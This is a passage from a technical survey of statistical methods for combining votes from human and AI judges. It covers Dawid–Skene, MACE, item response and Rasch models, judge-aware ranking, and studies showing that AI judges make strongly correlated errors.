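| 2 | shorter | shorter | shorter | 0% | 4% |
| 3 | longer | longer | shorter | 67% | 87% |
| 4 | shorter | shorter | longer | 33% | 13% |
| 5 | shorter | longer | longer | 67% | 73% |

The starting probabilities add up to 2.67, so the first estimate of prevalence is 2.67 / 5, or 53%. Ana voted "longer" on comparisons 1 and 3, whose probabilities add up to 1.67, so her estimated sensitivity is 1.67 / 2.67, or 62.5%. The probabilities that the shorter response is better add up to 2.33 over all five comparisons and to 2 over the three where she voted "shorter". Her estimated specificity is therefore 2 / 2.33, or 86%. The same calculation gives Ben a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 71%, and gives the AI judge 75% and 57%.

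These rates update the answers. In comparison 5, Ana voted "shorter" while Ben and the AI judge voted "longer". The two explanations have these weights:

- Longer is better: 0.533 × 0.375 × 0.875 × 0.75 = 0.131.
- Shorter is better: 0.467 × 0.857 × 0.286 × 0.429 = 0.049.

The new probability that the longer response is better is 0.131 / (0.131 + 0.049), or 73%. Comparison 3 had the same two-to-one vote, but its probability rises to 87% because the dissenting vote came from the AI judge, the least informative of the three labelers according to the first estimates.

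### Where the search ends

No round of EM lowers the likelihood, but the search can stop at a solution that is not the best one, or not the only best one. In the example, the probability for comparison 5 rises slowly over later rounds, passing 99% after about twenty, and in the final solution Ben has made no mistakes. A search that starts from Ana's votes stays at a solution in which Ana has made no mistakes and the shorter response is better in comparison 5. The recorded votes are equally probable under both solutions. A search that starts from the AI judge's votes stays at a solution in which the judge has made no mistakes, although the votes are only a quarter as probable under that solution.

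Five comparisons are far too few to estimate seven unknowns. The failure is easy to miss because the algorithm assigns certainty to its answer for comparison 5 whichever person it favors. One remedy is smoothing, which adds a small constant to every count before the division in the maximization step. This keeps every estimated error rate above zero, so no single vote can settle a comparison. Passonneau and Carpenter note that smoothing is equivalent to a prior, an assumption about plausible error rates that influences the estimates until enough data accumulate.

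Another remedy is to start EM from a better initial estimate. In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) split the workers into three groups and extend the three-labeler calculation to estimate each group's average confusion matrix from how the groups' votes vary together. They use these averages to estimate every worker's matrix, then run EM. They prove that, with enough workers and items, a single round of EM from this start gives nearly the best accuracy any method could achieve.

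In practice a majority-vote start did about as well. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on five crowdsourced datasets with known answers. The table gives the share of items each method got wrong:

| Task | Votes per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene, majority start | Dawid–Skene, three-group start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 39 | 24.1% | 11.1% | 10.1% |
| Whether one text implies another | 10 | 10.3% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
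| Document quality | 4.6 | 34.9% | 30.0% | 29.8% |
| Dog breeds | 9.1 | 19.6% | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| Relevance of search results | 5.8 | 26.9% | 15.7% | 15.9% |

Dawid–Skene was more accurate than majority vote on all five tasks, but the margins varied widely. It still got three in ten items wrong on the document task, which had the fewest votes per item.

Sparse votes also make it harder to judge the labelers. Zhang and colleagues show that the error in a labeler's estimated row for a given answer depends on how many items with that answer the labeler judged. If someone judges 50 comparisons and the longer response is better in 10% of them, only about five comparisons help estimate that person's sensitivity. If the true sensitivity were 80%, the estimate would have a standard error of 18 percentage points, even with an answer key.

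### Labelers who answer without looking

Some crowd workers maximize their pay by clicking quickly, perhaps always choosing the first option. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, built a model around this behavior. On each item, a labeler either gives the correct answer, with probability $\theta$, or ignores the item and picks answer $c$ with probability $\xi_c$:

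$$P(\text{vote } c \mid \text{correct answer } k) = \theta\,[c = k] + (1 - \theta)\,\xi_c.$$

The bracket is 1 if the vote is correct and 0 otherwise. A labeler who ignores the item can still be right by luck.

MACE has fewer unknowns than Dawid–Skene when there are many possible answers. With ten answers, MACE has 10 unknowns per labeler and Dawid–Skene has 90. With two answers, both models have two per labeler, and $\theta$ equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one. In MACE, the labeler who favors longer responses has a $\theta$ of 0.40 and picks "longer" 92% of the time when not looking. Someone who read every response carefully but overvalued length could produce the same votes. A low $\theta$ therefore means that a labeler's votes carry little information, not necessarily that the labeler was inattentive.

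MACE's main contribution for small datasets is its use of priors. Hovy and colleagues ran EM from 100 random starting points and kept the best fit. They also tried a version with a prior that favors values of $\theta$ near 0 or 1, because they assumed that most workers either try or don't. On a word-meaning task with 177 items, the correlation between $\theta$ and workers' true accuracy was 0.44 without this prior and 0.90 with it. Workers' average agreement with one another had a correlation of 0.81 with true accuracy, and their average kappa had a correlation of only 0.13.

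Better estimates of the workers did not always produce better answers. On the word-meaning task, MACE and the majority vote were both 99% accurate, because almost everyone was right. On the task of judging whether one text implies another, MACE raised accuracy from 90% to 93%. When Hovy and colleagues kept only the three quarters of items with the most certain posteriors, accuracy reached 98%. In simulations where most labelers were careless, MACE did worse with the prior than without it.

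### From error rates to vote weights

The posterior amounts to a weighted vote. Suppose each labeler is equally accurate whichever response is better, and each answer is correct half the time. Taking logarithms turns the products in Bayes' rule into sums, and a labeler with accuracy $a$ gets the weight

$$w = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

This is the log odds of a correct vote. The weights of votes for one answer are added, those for the other are subtracted, and the sign of the total gives the verdict. The accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% from the earlier three-labeler example give weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. The two weaker labelers' weights sum to 2.23, just enough to outvote the strongest. The weighted verdict therefore always matches the majority's, and it is right 90.2% of the time, compared with 90% for the best labeler alone. If the third labeler's accuracy were 65%, the first would outweigh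 the other two and decide every comparison.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) proves that no other way of combining the votes makes fewer mistakes on average, provided that the votes are conditionally independent and the accuracies are known. A labeler who is right 50% of the time gets a weight of zero. One who is right 30% of the time gets a negative weight, which reverses the vote and makes it as useful as a vote from a labeler who is right 70% of the time.

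If a labeler's accuracy depends on the correct answer, their "yes" and "no" votes need different weights. The calculation starts from the log odds of the prevalence. For a labeler with sensitivity $s$ and false-positive rate $f$, a "yes" vote adds $\ln(s/f)$ to the log odds of "yes", and a "no" vote adds $\ln((1-s)/(1-f))$. For the labeler who favors longer responses, a vote for the longer one adds 0.55, while a vote for the shorter one subtracts 2.20. This labeler's vote for the shorter response therefore counts four times as much as their vote for the longer one, and as much as a vote from an unbiased labeler who is 90% accurate.

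Such weights can overturn a majority. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two of three annotators choose a category that is correct for only 20% of items, while the third, who is the most accurate, chooses the other category. The model gives the majority's choice a probability of 11%.

Weighting matters most when good labelers are outnumbered. In *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, Gao and Zhou (2013) construct a case in which most workers are spammers. Adding workers in the same proportions does not make the majority vote reliably correct, but it shrinks the error of the Dawid–Skene estimate exponentially.

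The proofs do not guarantee the same gains when the weights are estimated. A labeler who gets three out of three answers right would have an estimated accuracy of 100% and therefore an infinite weight. Li, who had checked labels to count right answers against, avoids this by adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, which gives the labeler the same weight as an accuracy of 80%. In theory, an extra judge can never make the best possible verdict less accurate, but in Li's tests, dropping weak judges sometimes improved accuracy.

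### What the algorithm adds to panels of AI judges

Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues (2025) tested Dawid–Skene on AI judges in *SkillAggregation* and developed a method that also uses the text of each item. Their method trains GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to predict the judges' votes from the text. These predictions must go through a single estimated probability for each item, which replaces the single prevalence for the whole dataset. The method then combines that probability with the votes, weighted by each judge's estimated sensitivity and specificity. A penalty keeps overconfident judges from gaining too much influence, and one version lets a judge's error rates vary with the text.

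The first panels consisted of eight to ten open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They checked dialogue replies for invented facts (HaluEval), judged whether answers were true (TruthfulQA), and predicted which of two chatbot responses a person had preferred (Chatbot Arena). On Chatbot Arena the researchers also had the judges see each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The table gives accuracy, with the text-dependent version of the new method in the last row:

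| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | Chatbot Arena | Chatbot Arena, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 76.2% | 67.5% | 63.9% | 66.3% |
| Dawid–Skene | 76.8% | 67.8% | 64.7% | 66.5% |
| SkillAggregation | 81.1% | 68.8% | 64.4% | 66.9% |

Plain Dawid–Skene did best on human preferences when the judges saw each pair only once, but it led the majority vote by only 0.8 points. Showing the pairs in both orders raised the majority vote's score by 2.4 points and cut that lead to 0.1. Sun and colleagues conclude that part of the original lead came from correcting position bias. With five judges of around 70 billion parameters, the two methods were nearly tied on Chatbot Arena, at 70.6%, and the best single judge scored 70.8%.

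About half of the large gain over majority voting on HaluEval came from letting a model read the text, since GPT-2 trained only to reproduce the majority vote already reached 78.8%. SkillAggregation also needed 250 checked labels to choose its settings and a small number to remove judges that performed near or below chance. The researchers observed that the judges sometimes made correlated errors, which the method does not correct.

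### Can the posterior warn of a wrong verdict?

A developer might accept the comparisons with confident posteriors and send the rest to people. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (October 2026) tested this idea in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* on five benchmarks with panels of 5 to 17 AI judges. They fitted Dawid–Skene to half of the items without the answer key. On a separate fifth of the items, they ranked the panel's majority verdicts by posterior entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They then used the answer key to check whether the uncertain verdicts were the wrong ones.

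The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Dawid–Skene entropy scored between 0.55 and 0.73. On Chatbot Arena it scored 0.67, compared with 0.63 for the plain split of the votes. Keeping only the half of the Chatbot Arena comparisons with the lowest entropy reduced the majority verdict's disagreement with the human preference from 34% to 22%.

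The posterior cannot reveal when all the labelers are wrong together. If three independent labelers have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, and each of the two possible answers is correct half the time, every unanimous verdict gets a probability of 98.8%. A verdict on which all three are wrong gets the same probability as a correct one, because the votes are the same. The maximization step then counts the mistaken verdict as a nearly certain success for each labeler, which raises their estimated accuracies.

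Ba and colleagues checked this limit by comparing right and wrong verdicts with identical vote patterns. Dawid–Skene entropy necessarily scored exactly 0.5 because it depends only on the votes. Their own risk score reached 0.69 because it also uses the probabilities the judges assigned to each answer and, on three of the benchmarks, how these changed when the researchers swapped the responses or reworded the instructions. On one Chatbot Arena comparison, all the judges chose the wrong response, but the score marked the verdict as risky because the fitted model showed extreme sensitivity to the order of the responses. An error that all the judges make confidently and in every condition can still get a low risk score, and the researchers warn against treating a low score as a guarantee of correctness.

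## What changes when comparisons differ in difficulty and labelers in strictness?

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that each labeler's error rates are the same on every comparison. But some pairs of responses are much harder to judge than others, so labelers who work independently still tend to make mistakes on the same pairs. A model with no term for difficulty counts these shared mistakes as evidence that the labelers are accurate. Labelers who score responses one at a time also differ in strictness. Psychometricians built models for both problems, and researchers have recently fitted them to AI judges. The standard versions assume that all labelers measure a single quality, and several of these studies give reasons to doubt that assumption.

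### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory is the statistical study of test questions and the people who answer them. In its two-parameter logistic form, the chance that labeler $j$ judges comparison $i$ correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i(\theta_j - b_i)}}.$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the labeler's ability and $b_i$ is the comparison's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The discrimination $\alpha_i$ sets how sharply the chance of a correct vote rises with ability. A labeler whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time. One whose ability is one unit above the difficulty is right 73% of the time if the discrimination is 1, and 95% of the time if it is 3. Setting every discrimination to 1 gives the simpler Rasch model of 1960.

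A hard enough exam question can push the success rate toward zero, but a labeler choosing between two responses can be right half the time by guessing. An accuracy below 50% therefore means that the comparison misleads the labeler. A three-parameter version adds a floor for lucky guesses, which would be one half for two responses.

Examiners usually fit these models with an answer key. In 2009 Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced GLAD, a version for crowdsourcing that needs no key. It multiplies the labeler's ability by the item's ease, $\beta_i$, which is always positive:

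$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta_j \beta_i}}.$$

As a comparison's ease approaches zero, every labeler's accuracy approaches 50%. A labeler with negative ability is usually wrong. GLAD uses EM to estimate the answers, abilities and ease together, and the labelers can be people or machines.

Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on 1,000 simulated images, half easy and half hard, with 50 labelers. All the labelers were right on the easy images. On the hard ones, good labelers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD mislabeled 4.5% of the images, compared with 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for majority vote. The paper gives the ratio as 25 good labelers to one bad, but majority vote would have made almost no mistakes with that mix, so the ratio must have been 25 bad to one good.

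GLAD has the advantage because it can lower the bad labelers' weight on images where they are close to guessing, while Dawid–Skene has to use the same weights for every image. Over all images, the bad labelers are 77% accurate and the good ones 97.5%, so by the log-odds rule, a good labeler's vote is worth about three bad labelers' votes. On the hard images, it should be worth about eighteen.

On real data, GLAD agreed with two certified experts on 78% of 160 photographs of smiles, compared with 72% for majority vote. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) fitted the one-, two- and three-parameter models to six crowdsourced datasets, both with and without the correct answers. The two sets of ability estimates matched well on every dataset except one, which had only three labels per image. Without the answers, the models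 recovered difficulty less reliably than ability, and discrimination and the guessing floor less reliably still. They produced the best labels on four of the six datasets, but by small margins. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that ability estimates could be biased for annotators with valid minority views.

### Why difficulty makes labelers look alike

Suppose half the comparisons are easy and half are hard, and two labelers each judge 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones correctly. Neither labeler sees the other's votes, and their mistakes are independent within each half.

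| | Easy half | Hard half | All comparisons | Predicted from 75% accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each labeler right | 95% | 55% | 75% | 75% |
| Both right | 90.25% | 30.25% | 60.25% | 56.25% |
| Both wrong | 0.25% | 20.25% | 10.25% | 6.25% |
| Agreement | 90.5% | 50.5% | 70.5% | 62.5% |

Across all comparisons, the labelers share more errors than they would if their errors were conditionally independent. When one labeler makes a mistake, the comparison is more likely to be a hard one, so the other labeler is more likely to make a mistake too.

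With three such labelers, the formula based on agreement rates would estimate their accuracy at 82%, when it is actually 75%. Their average reliability (twice the accuracy minus one) is 0.5, so if reliability were the same on every comparison, the average product of two labelers' reliabilities would be 0.25. But reliability is 0.9 on the easy half and 0.1 on the hard half, and this variance adds 0.16, which raises the average product to 0.41. The formula uses 0.41 as the square of the average reliability, which gives a reliability of 0.64 and therefore an accuracy of 82%.

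Estimating sensitivity and specificity separately corrected the inflated agreement that length bias produced earlier. It does not correct the same inflation when differences in difficulty cause it, because comparisons can be hard whichever response is better. The developer has to add a difficulty term to the model or sort the comparisons by difficulty in advance.

Difficulty of this kind can explain only some shared errors. If no comparison misleads a labeler more than half the time, at most half of one labeler's mistakes can coincide with another's. The two inaccurate labelers in the first section were each wrong on 30% of comparisons and both wrong on 25%, well above the 15% limit, so some comparisons must have actively misled both of them. GLAD has no term for such comparisons, so if every labeler on a panel has positive ability and they all choose the wrong response, it infers that the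 comparison was easy and that they were all correct.

### Strict and lenient raters

Many AI judges score one response at a time against a list of criteria, and developers turn the scores into preferences. For this kind of data, John Linacre proposed the many-facet Rasch model in 1989. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, present it as a set of separate contributions to each score:

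$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = q_n - \delta_i - \lambda_j - \tau_k.$$

The quality of the work is $q_n$, the difficulty of scoring high on criterion $i$ is $\delta_i$, and the rater's severity is $\lambda_j$. The threshold $\tau_k$ is the added difficulty of moving from score $k-1$ to score $k$. On a pass-or-fail rating, if a response's quality is one unit above the bar, an average rater passes it 73% of the time, a rater one unit stricter 50%, and a rater two units stricter 27%. If "pass" counts as "yes", the stricter raters have lower sensitivity and higher specificity.

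A rater's severity cancels out when the same rater scores both responses, because it lowers both scores equally. When a lenient rater scores one response and a strict rater scores the other, the difference in severity can reverse the preference. Ratings also show only how severe raters are relative to each other. If every rater became one unit more lenient and every response one unit worse, the predicted scores would stay the same, so the ratings alone can't show whether the panel as a whole is lenient.

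AI judges differ far more in severity than trained people do. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart, although every model's scores had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with human scores. On 1,400 English essays, the spread among the AI judges was 15–33% of the score range, while two trained people differed by about 1%. Moving to a newer version of a model shifted severity by up to 133 points.

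Asking the same judge repeatedly made its scores more stable but no closer to human ones. Calibrating each judge on 30 to 100 human-scored essays removed most of the error that calibration could fix. In the worst case, calibration reduced the share of essays wrongly failed from 56% to 10%.

Machine raters can be stricter or more lenient than human raters. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) compared human raters with a language model and an older machine-learning system. The language model was the most lenient, the older system was the strictest, and the human raters were in between.

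### Do people and AI judges measure the same quality?

A single severity value describes a judge only if the judge is equally strict about everything. Sachdeva and Boudol tested this with social media comments that thousands of people had rated on ten questions about hatefulness. They gave nine language models the same questions and placed their answers on the same scale as the human ratings. All nine called comments hateful more readily than the median person, but the size of the difference depended on the question. The models were especially likely to apply the overall label "hate speech", but generally less likely than their overall severity predicted to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 departed significantly from what a single severity value predicts.

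A scale built only from the models' ratings still ranked nearly 6,000 comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Assuming a single quality therefore worked reasonably well for ranking comments but poorly for deciding which to flag.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker match on news summaries. Eight people and 17 small open language models had all rated 1,600 summaries on four criteria, and the researchers fitted the many-facet model separately to each group's ratings. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. Weak raters explain part of the gap, since the rank correlation rose to 0.69 when the researchers kept only the three human experts and the seven larger models.

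The AI judges and the people also found different cases hard. Cong and colleagues measured how far ratings fell from the fitted model's predictions, and these deviations had a correlation of 0.15 between the two groups. They classed a case as hard if its deviation was above the group's median. For factual consistency with the source, 75% of cases were hard for the AI judges and 51% for the people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. The model gives each summary a single quality value across all four criteria, so a well-written summary with invented facts would produce large deviations even if everyone rated it carefully. Some of the apparent difficulty may therefore come from using one value to represent several qualities.

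A judge can even be precise while measuring something other than what people measure, so precision figures alone can mislead a developer about which judges to trust. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) estimated what share of the variation in a judge's quality estimates was real rather than statistical noise. For seven AI judges rating images, the share was between 80% and 96%, the highest of any task tested. Yet their image ratings had almost no correlation with human ratings, while the correlations on text were between 0.2 and 0.5.

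### Ranking models and judges together

Developers often want to know which of several language models is best, rather than which of two responses is. The Bradley–Terry model, which reward models use for single responses, can answer this if each language model gets one score, $s$, that applies to all its responses. The chance that model A beats model B then depends only on $s_A - s_B$, whichever judge is voting. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each judge $k$ a discrimination $\gamma_k$:

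$$P(\text{judge } k \text{ prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_k(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

When every judge's discrimination is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If A's score is one point higher than B's, a judge with a discrimination of 2 prefers A 88% of the time, and a judge with a discrimination of 0.5 prefers A 62% of the time. The formula has the same form as GLAD's, with discrimination in place of ability and the gap between scores in place of ease. Models with close scores are therefore hard to compare, but the choice of prompt has no effect on difficulty.

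Fitting the formula to the votes estimates all the scores and discriminations at once. Xu and colleagues prove that unlimited votes would determine them under three conditions:

- At least two models have different scores. If all were equal, every judge would split evenly and discrimination would have no effect.
- The developer fixes the zero point and unit of the scale. Doubling every score and halving every discrimination changes no prediction, so only the ratios between judges' discriminations have meaning.
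- Every judge's discrimination is positive. This excludes the mirror solution, in which the ranking is upside down.

The third condition is stricter than the one Bonald and Combes use, which allows some labelers to be worse than chance. But two judges are enough here, because the logistic formula requires a sharper judge's win rates to be farther from 50% on every pair of models with different scores. The earlier methods needed three judges or a second set of prompts.

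In simulations, the judge-aware model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores about 95% of the time. The ordinary model's intervals contained them less often, and more data lowered the rate further because the intervals narrowed around biased estimates. Xu and colleagues also had 10 AI judges compare models from Chatbot Arena. The judge-aware ranking of 20 models had a rank correlation of 0.996 with the human ranking, compared with 0.970 for the ordinary model. GPT-4 ranked first under the judge-aware model and third under the ordinary one.

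In another test, with 45 models and 18 judges, the judge-aware scores stabilized after fewer comparisons than the ordinary scores. The researchers measured stability against each method's own result on the full data, so it doesn't show which method was more accurate. They also report narrower intervals for the judge-aware scores on Chatbot Arena, with an average width of 0.264 instead of 0.278. But these intervals are wider relative to the range of scores, which is 1.31 points from the best model to the worst, compared with 1.93 for the ordinary scores.

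### A consistent judge with a different criterion

In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) developed a similar model that uses judges' stated probabilities instead of their votes. It ranked texts better than plain averaging did. The judges it rated as reliable tended to have few preference cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a judge rates texts on a single scale, only noise can produce a cycle, so cycles are a useful warning. But high discrimination may show only that a judge is consistent, since a judge who always prefers the longer text also has no cycles.

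The judge-aware model can give misleading results when judges apply different criteria. For example, suppose four models cover every combination of long or short and accurate or inaccurate responses. Two judges favor long responses, a third favors accurate ones, and all three are equally good at telling responses apart by their own criterion. The best fit of the judge-aware model ranks the four models by length and gives the third judge a discrimination of zero, as if that judge voted at random. More votes would only make this result more certain.

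Fitting the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to each judge separately would reveal the difference. A coin-flipper's votes give all models about the same score, while the third judge's votes clearly separate the accurate models from the inaccurate ones. A developer should run this check before discarding a judge with low discrimination. The check shows that the judges disagree about what is better, but not whose criterion the developer should adopt. A later section covers cultural consensus theory, a set of models from anthropology that deals with groups that hold different answers.

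When the unwanted criterion is known, the developer can add it to the formula. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) added terms for position, length, and whether the judge and the responding model belong to the same family to a Bradley–Terry model of votes from MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations. Between otherwise equal responses, one longer by one standard deviation won 54% of the time, and one from the judge's own model family won 60% of the time.

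Both corrections rest on assumptions that we can't confirm from the votes. If longer responses are more helpful, removing the effect of length also removes some of the real difference in quality. If one judge cast all the votes, favoritism toward its own model family would look the same as that family being better, so estimating favoritism requires judges from other families. Katoch and colleagues name the single scale of ability as a limitation of their framework, because language models have several distinct abilities.

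Some disagreement between judges matters little for a ranking. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry model expects judges to split when two items are nearly equal, and errors on these pairs tend to average out. Errors on pairs whose items are far apart do more damage because they tend to push an item's score in one direction. Agreement rates count both kinds of error equally. The paper also holds that judges and people agree on which cases are hard. This can be true alongside the seemingly contrary finding of Cong and colleagues, who looked at the difficulty that remained after their model had accounted for quality.

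### Ranking without knowing how accurate the judges are

A ranking of models can be correct even if the judges' accuracy can't be determined. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) worked out when this is possible for judges who grade answers one at a time. They drop the logistic formula and treat the distribution of grades a judge gives each model as a point in a simplex, a geometric figure that is a line segment for two grades and a triangle for three. The corners of a smaller figure inside the simplex represent the judge's error rates, and a model's true grades determine where its point lies between those corners.

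With two grades, such as right and wrong, one judge is enough to rank the models under two assumptions. The judge must have the same error rates for every model, which Vossler and colleagues call constancy, and must be more likely to pass a right answer than a wrong one. A model's pass rate is then the same straight-line function of its true rate as in the two-judge method. The slope is unknown but positive, so ranking the models by pass rate gives the correct order. If judges may treat their own answers differently, two judges and at least four models are enough.

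A judge's error rates aren't constant across models if one model is better at making wrong answers look right. Suppose model X is right 60% of the time and model Y 70%, and the judge passes 90% of right answers from either. If it also passes 50% of X's wrong answers but only 20% of Y's, X's pass rate is 74% and Y's is 69%, so the worse model ranks first.

With three or more grades, constancy no longer guarantees a ranking. Suppose a judge grades many answers from models A and B on a scale from 1 to 3:

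| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, as graded | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.00 |
| B, as graded | 30% | 36% | 34% | 2.04 |
| A, if the judge gives a quarter of true 2s a 1 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.20 |
| B, if the judge gives a quarter of true 2s a 1 | 18% | 48% | 34% | 2.16 |

B is better if the judge makes no mistakes, but A is better if the judge is too harsh on a quarter of the middling answers. Both explanations fit the grades exactly, and in both the judge treats the two models alike.

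Vossler and colleagues prove that adding judges does not remove this ambiguity when the only information used is how often each judge gives each grade. The earlier methods, for which three labelers are enough even with three possible answers, also use how the judges' grades vary together. This is informative about accuracy only under an assumption such as conditional independence. Vossler and colleagues avoid that assumption because they expect judges' grades to be correlated.

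They suggest stating plausible error rates as a Bayesian prior and checking how much the ranking changes under different priors. In their tests, two AI judges graded 19 models on questions in science (GPQA), many subjects (MMLU Pro) and mathematics (Omni-MATH). They also reanalyzed existing grades of summaries (TLDR). Each cell gives the correlation with the true ranking, then the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value:

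| Method | GPQA | MMLU Pro | Omni-MATH | TLDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, with constancy relaxed | 0.81, 85% | 0.82, 94% | 0.75, 72% | 0.91, 92% |
| Average grade, bootstrap intervals | 0.72, 72% | 0.83, 90% | 0.76, 54% | 0.89, 73% |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.74, 63% | 0.84, 79% | 0.76, 46% | 0.90, 77% |

The Bayesian method gave better-calibrated intervals on all four tasks, but a better ranking on only two. On Omni-MATH, 56% of the intervals contained the true value under strict constancy, and 90% did when the researchers relaxed that assumption much further. The "true" grades for that task also came from AI judges, but these judges were given the reference solution.

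## How often do labelers make the same mistakes?

AI judges make the same mistakes far more often than they would if their errors were conditionally independent, even when different companies built them. In the most direct measurement, nine judges provided about as much independent information as two. People seem to share fewer mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker, and some annotators now use language models to do their work.

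### The same wrong answers across hundreds of models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They used data from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions.

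HELM's questions have three wrong options, so two models that both answer incorrectly would match 33% of the time if they chose among those options at random. The average pair matched 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

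Two models can match more often than random choice predicts just because some wrong options look right to almost everyone, so the differences between pairs are more informative. On Hugging Face, a shared developer raised the matching rate by 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture by 7.6, while on HELM a shared developer raised it by 2.2. Accurate models also matched more often than weak ones, even after the researchers controlled for these links. The same was true when 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions, but there the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from chance.

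Shared mistakes can inflate scores when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used one strong model as the judge and graded all the others against its answers. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because the judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it makes the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lose credit for correct answers to questions that the judge gets wrong.

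### Measuring overlap when there are only two answers

A preference comparison has only one wrong answer, so two labelers who are both wrong always agree. The useful quantity is how often they are wrong together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA that also takes account of how probable a model considers each answer. For plain votes between two answers, it reduces to

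$$\frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items on which both labelers are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share their accuracies would predict if they made mistakes independently. The formula resembles the one for kappa, but kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each labeler gives each answer. Both pairs of labelers in the first section had a kappa of 0.8, but with this formula the accurate pair scores −0.05 and the inaccurate pair, which shared 25 errors, scores 0.76.

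Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

They also had 9 AI judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, with 51% right against 41%. In another experiment, small models labeled training data for larger ones. The larger models improved more when their mistakes had differed from the small models'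 mistakes. Both results are correlations, and the researchers note that to prove cause they would need a way to make one model less similar to another without making it less capable.

### Nine judges, about two votes

A panel's shared errors can be expressed as an effective number of votes. Give each of $k$ judges a 1 for a mistake and a 0 for a right answer. Suppose these scores have variance $v$ and an average correlation of $r$ between judges. The variance of the panel's average score is then

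$$\frac{v}{k}\bigl(1 + (k-1)\,r\bigr).$$

For $n$ independent judges it would be $v/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges whose average would vary as much as the panel's:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

Nine judges count as nine independent votes if their errors are uncorrelated, and as one if their errors are perfectly correlated. As a panel grows, its effective number of votes approaches $1/r$, where $r$ is the correlation between judges' errors, so a correlation of 0.4 keeps even a huge panel below 2.5 votes.

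*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula, which the statistician Leslie Kish devised for survey sampling, to nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct.

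The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. Panels of five averaged 1.96, so adding four more judges gained only 0.22. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The average correlation was 0.44 within a company and 0.39 across companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies, had the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.60. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the answers left the effective number of votes at about 2.2. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

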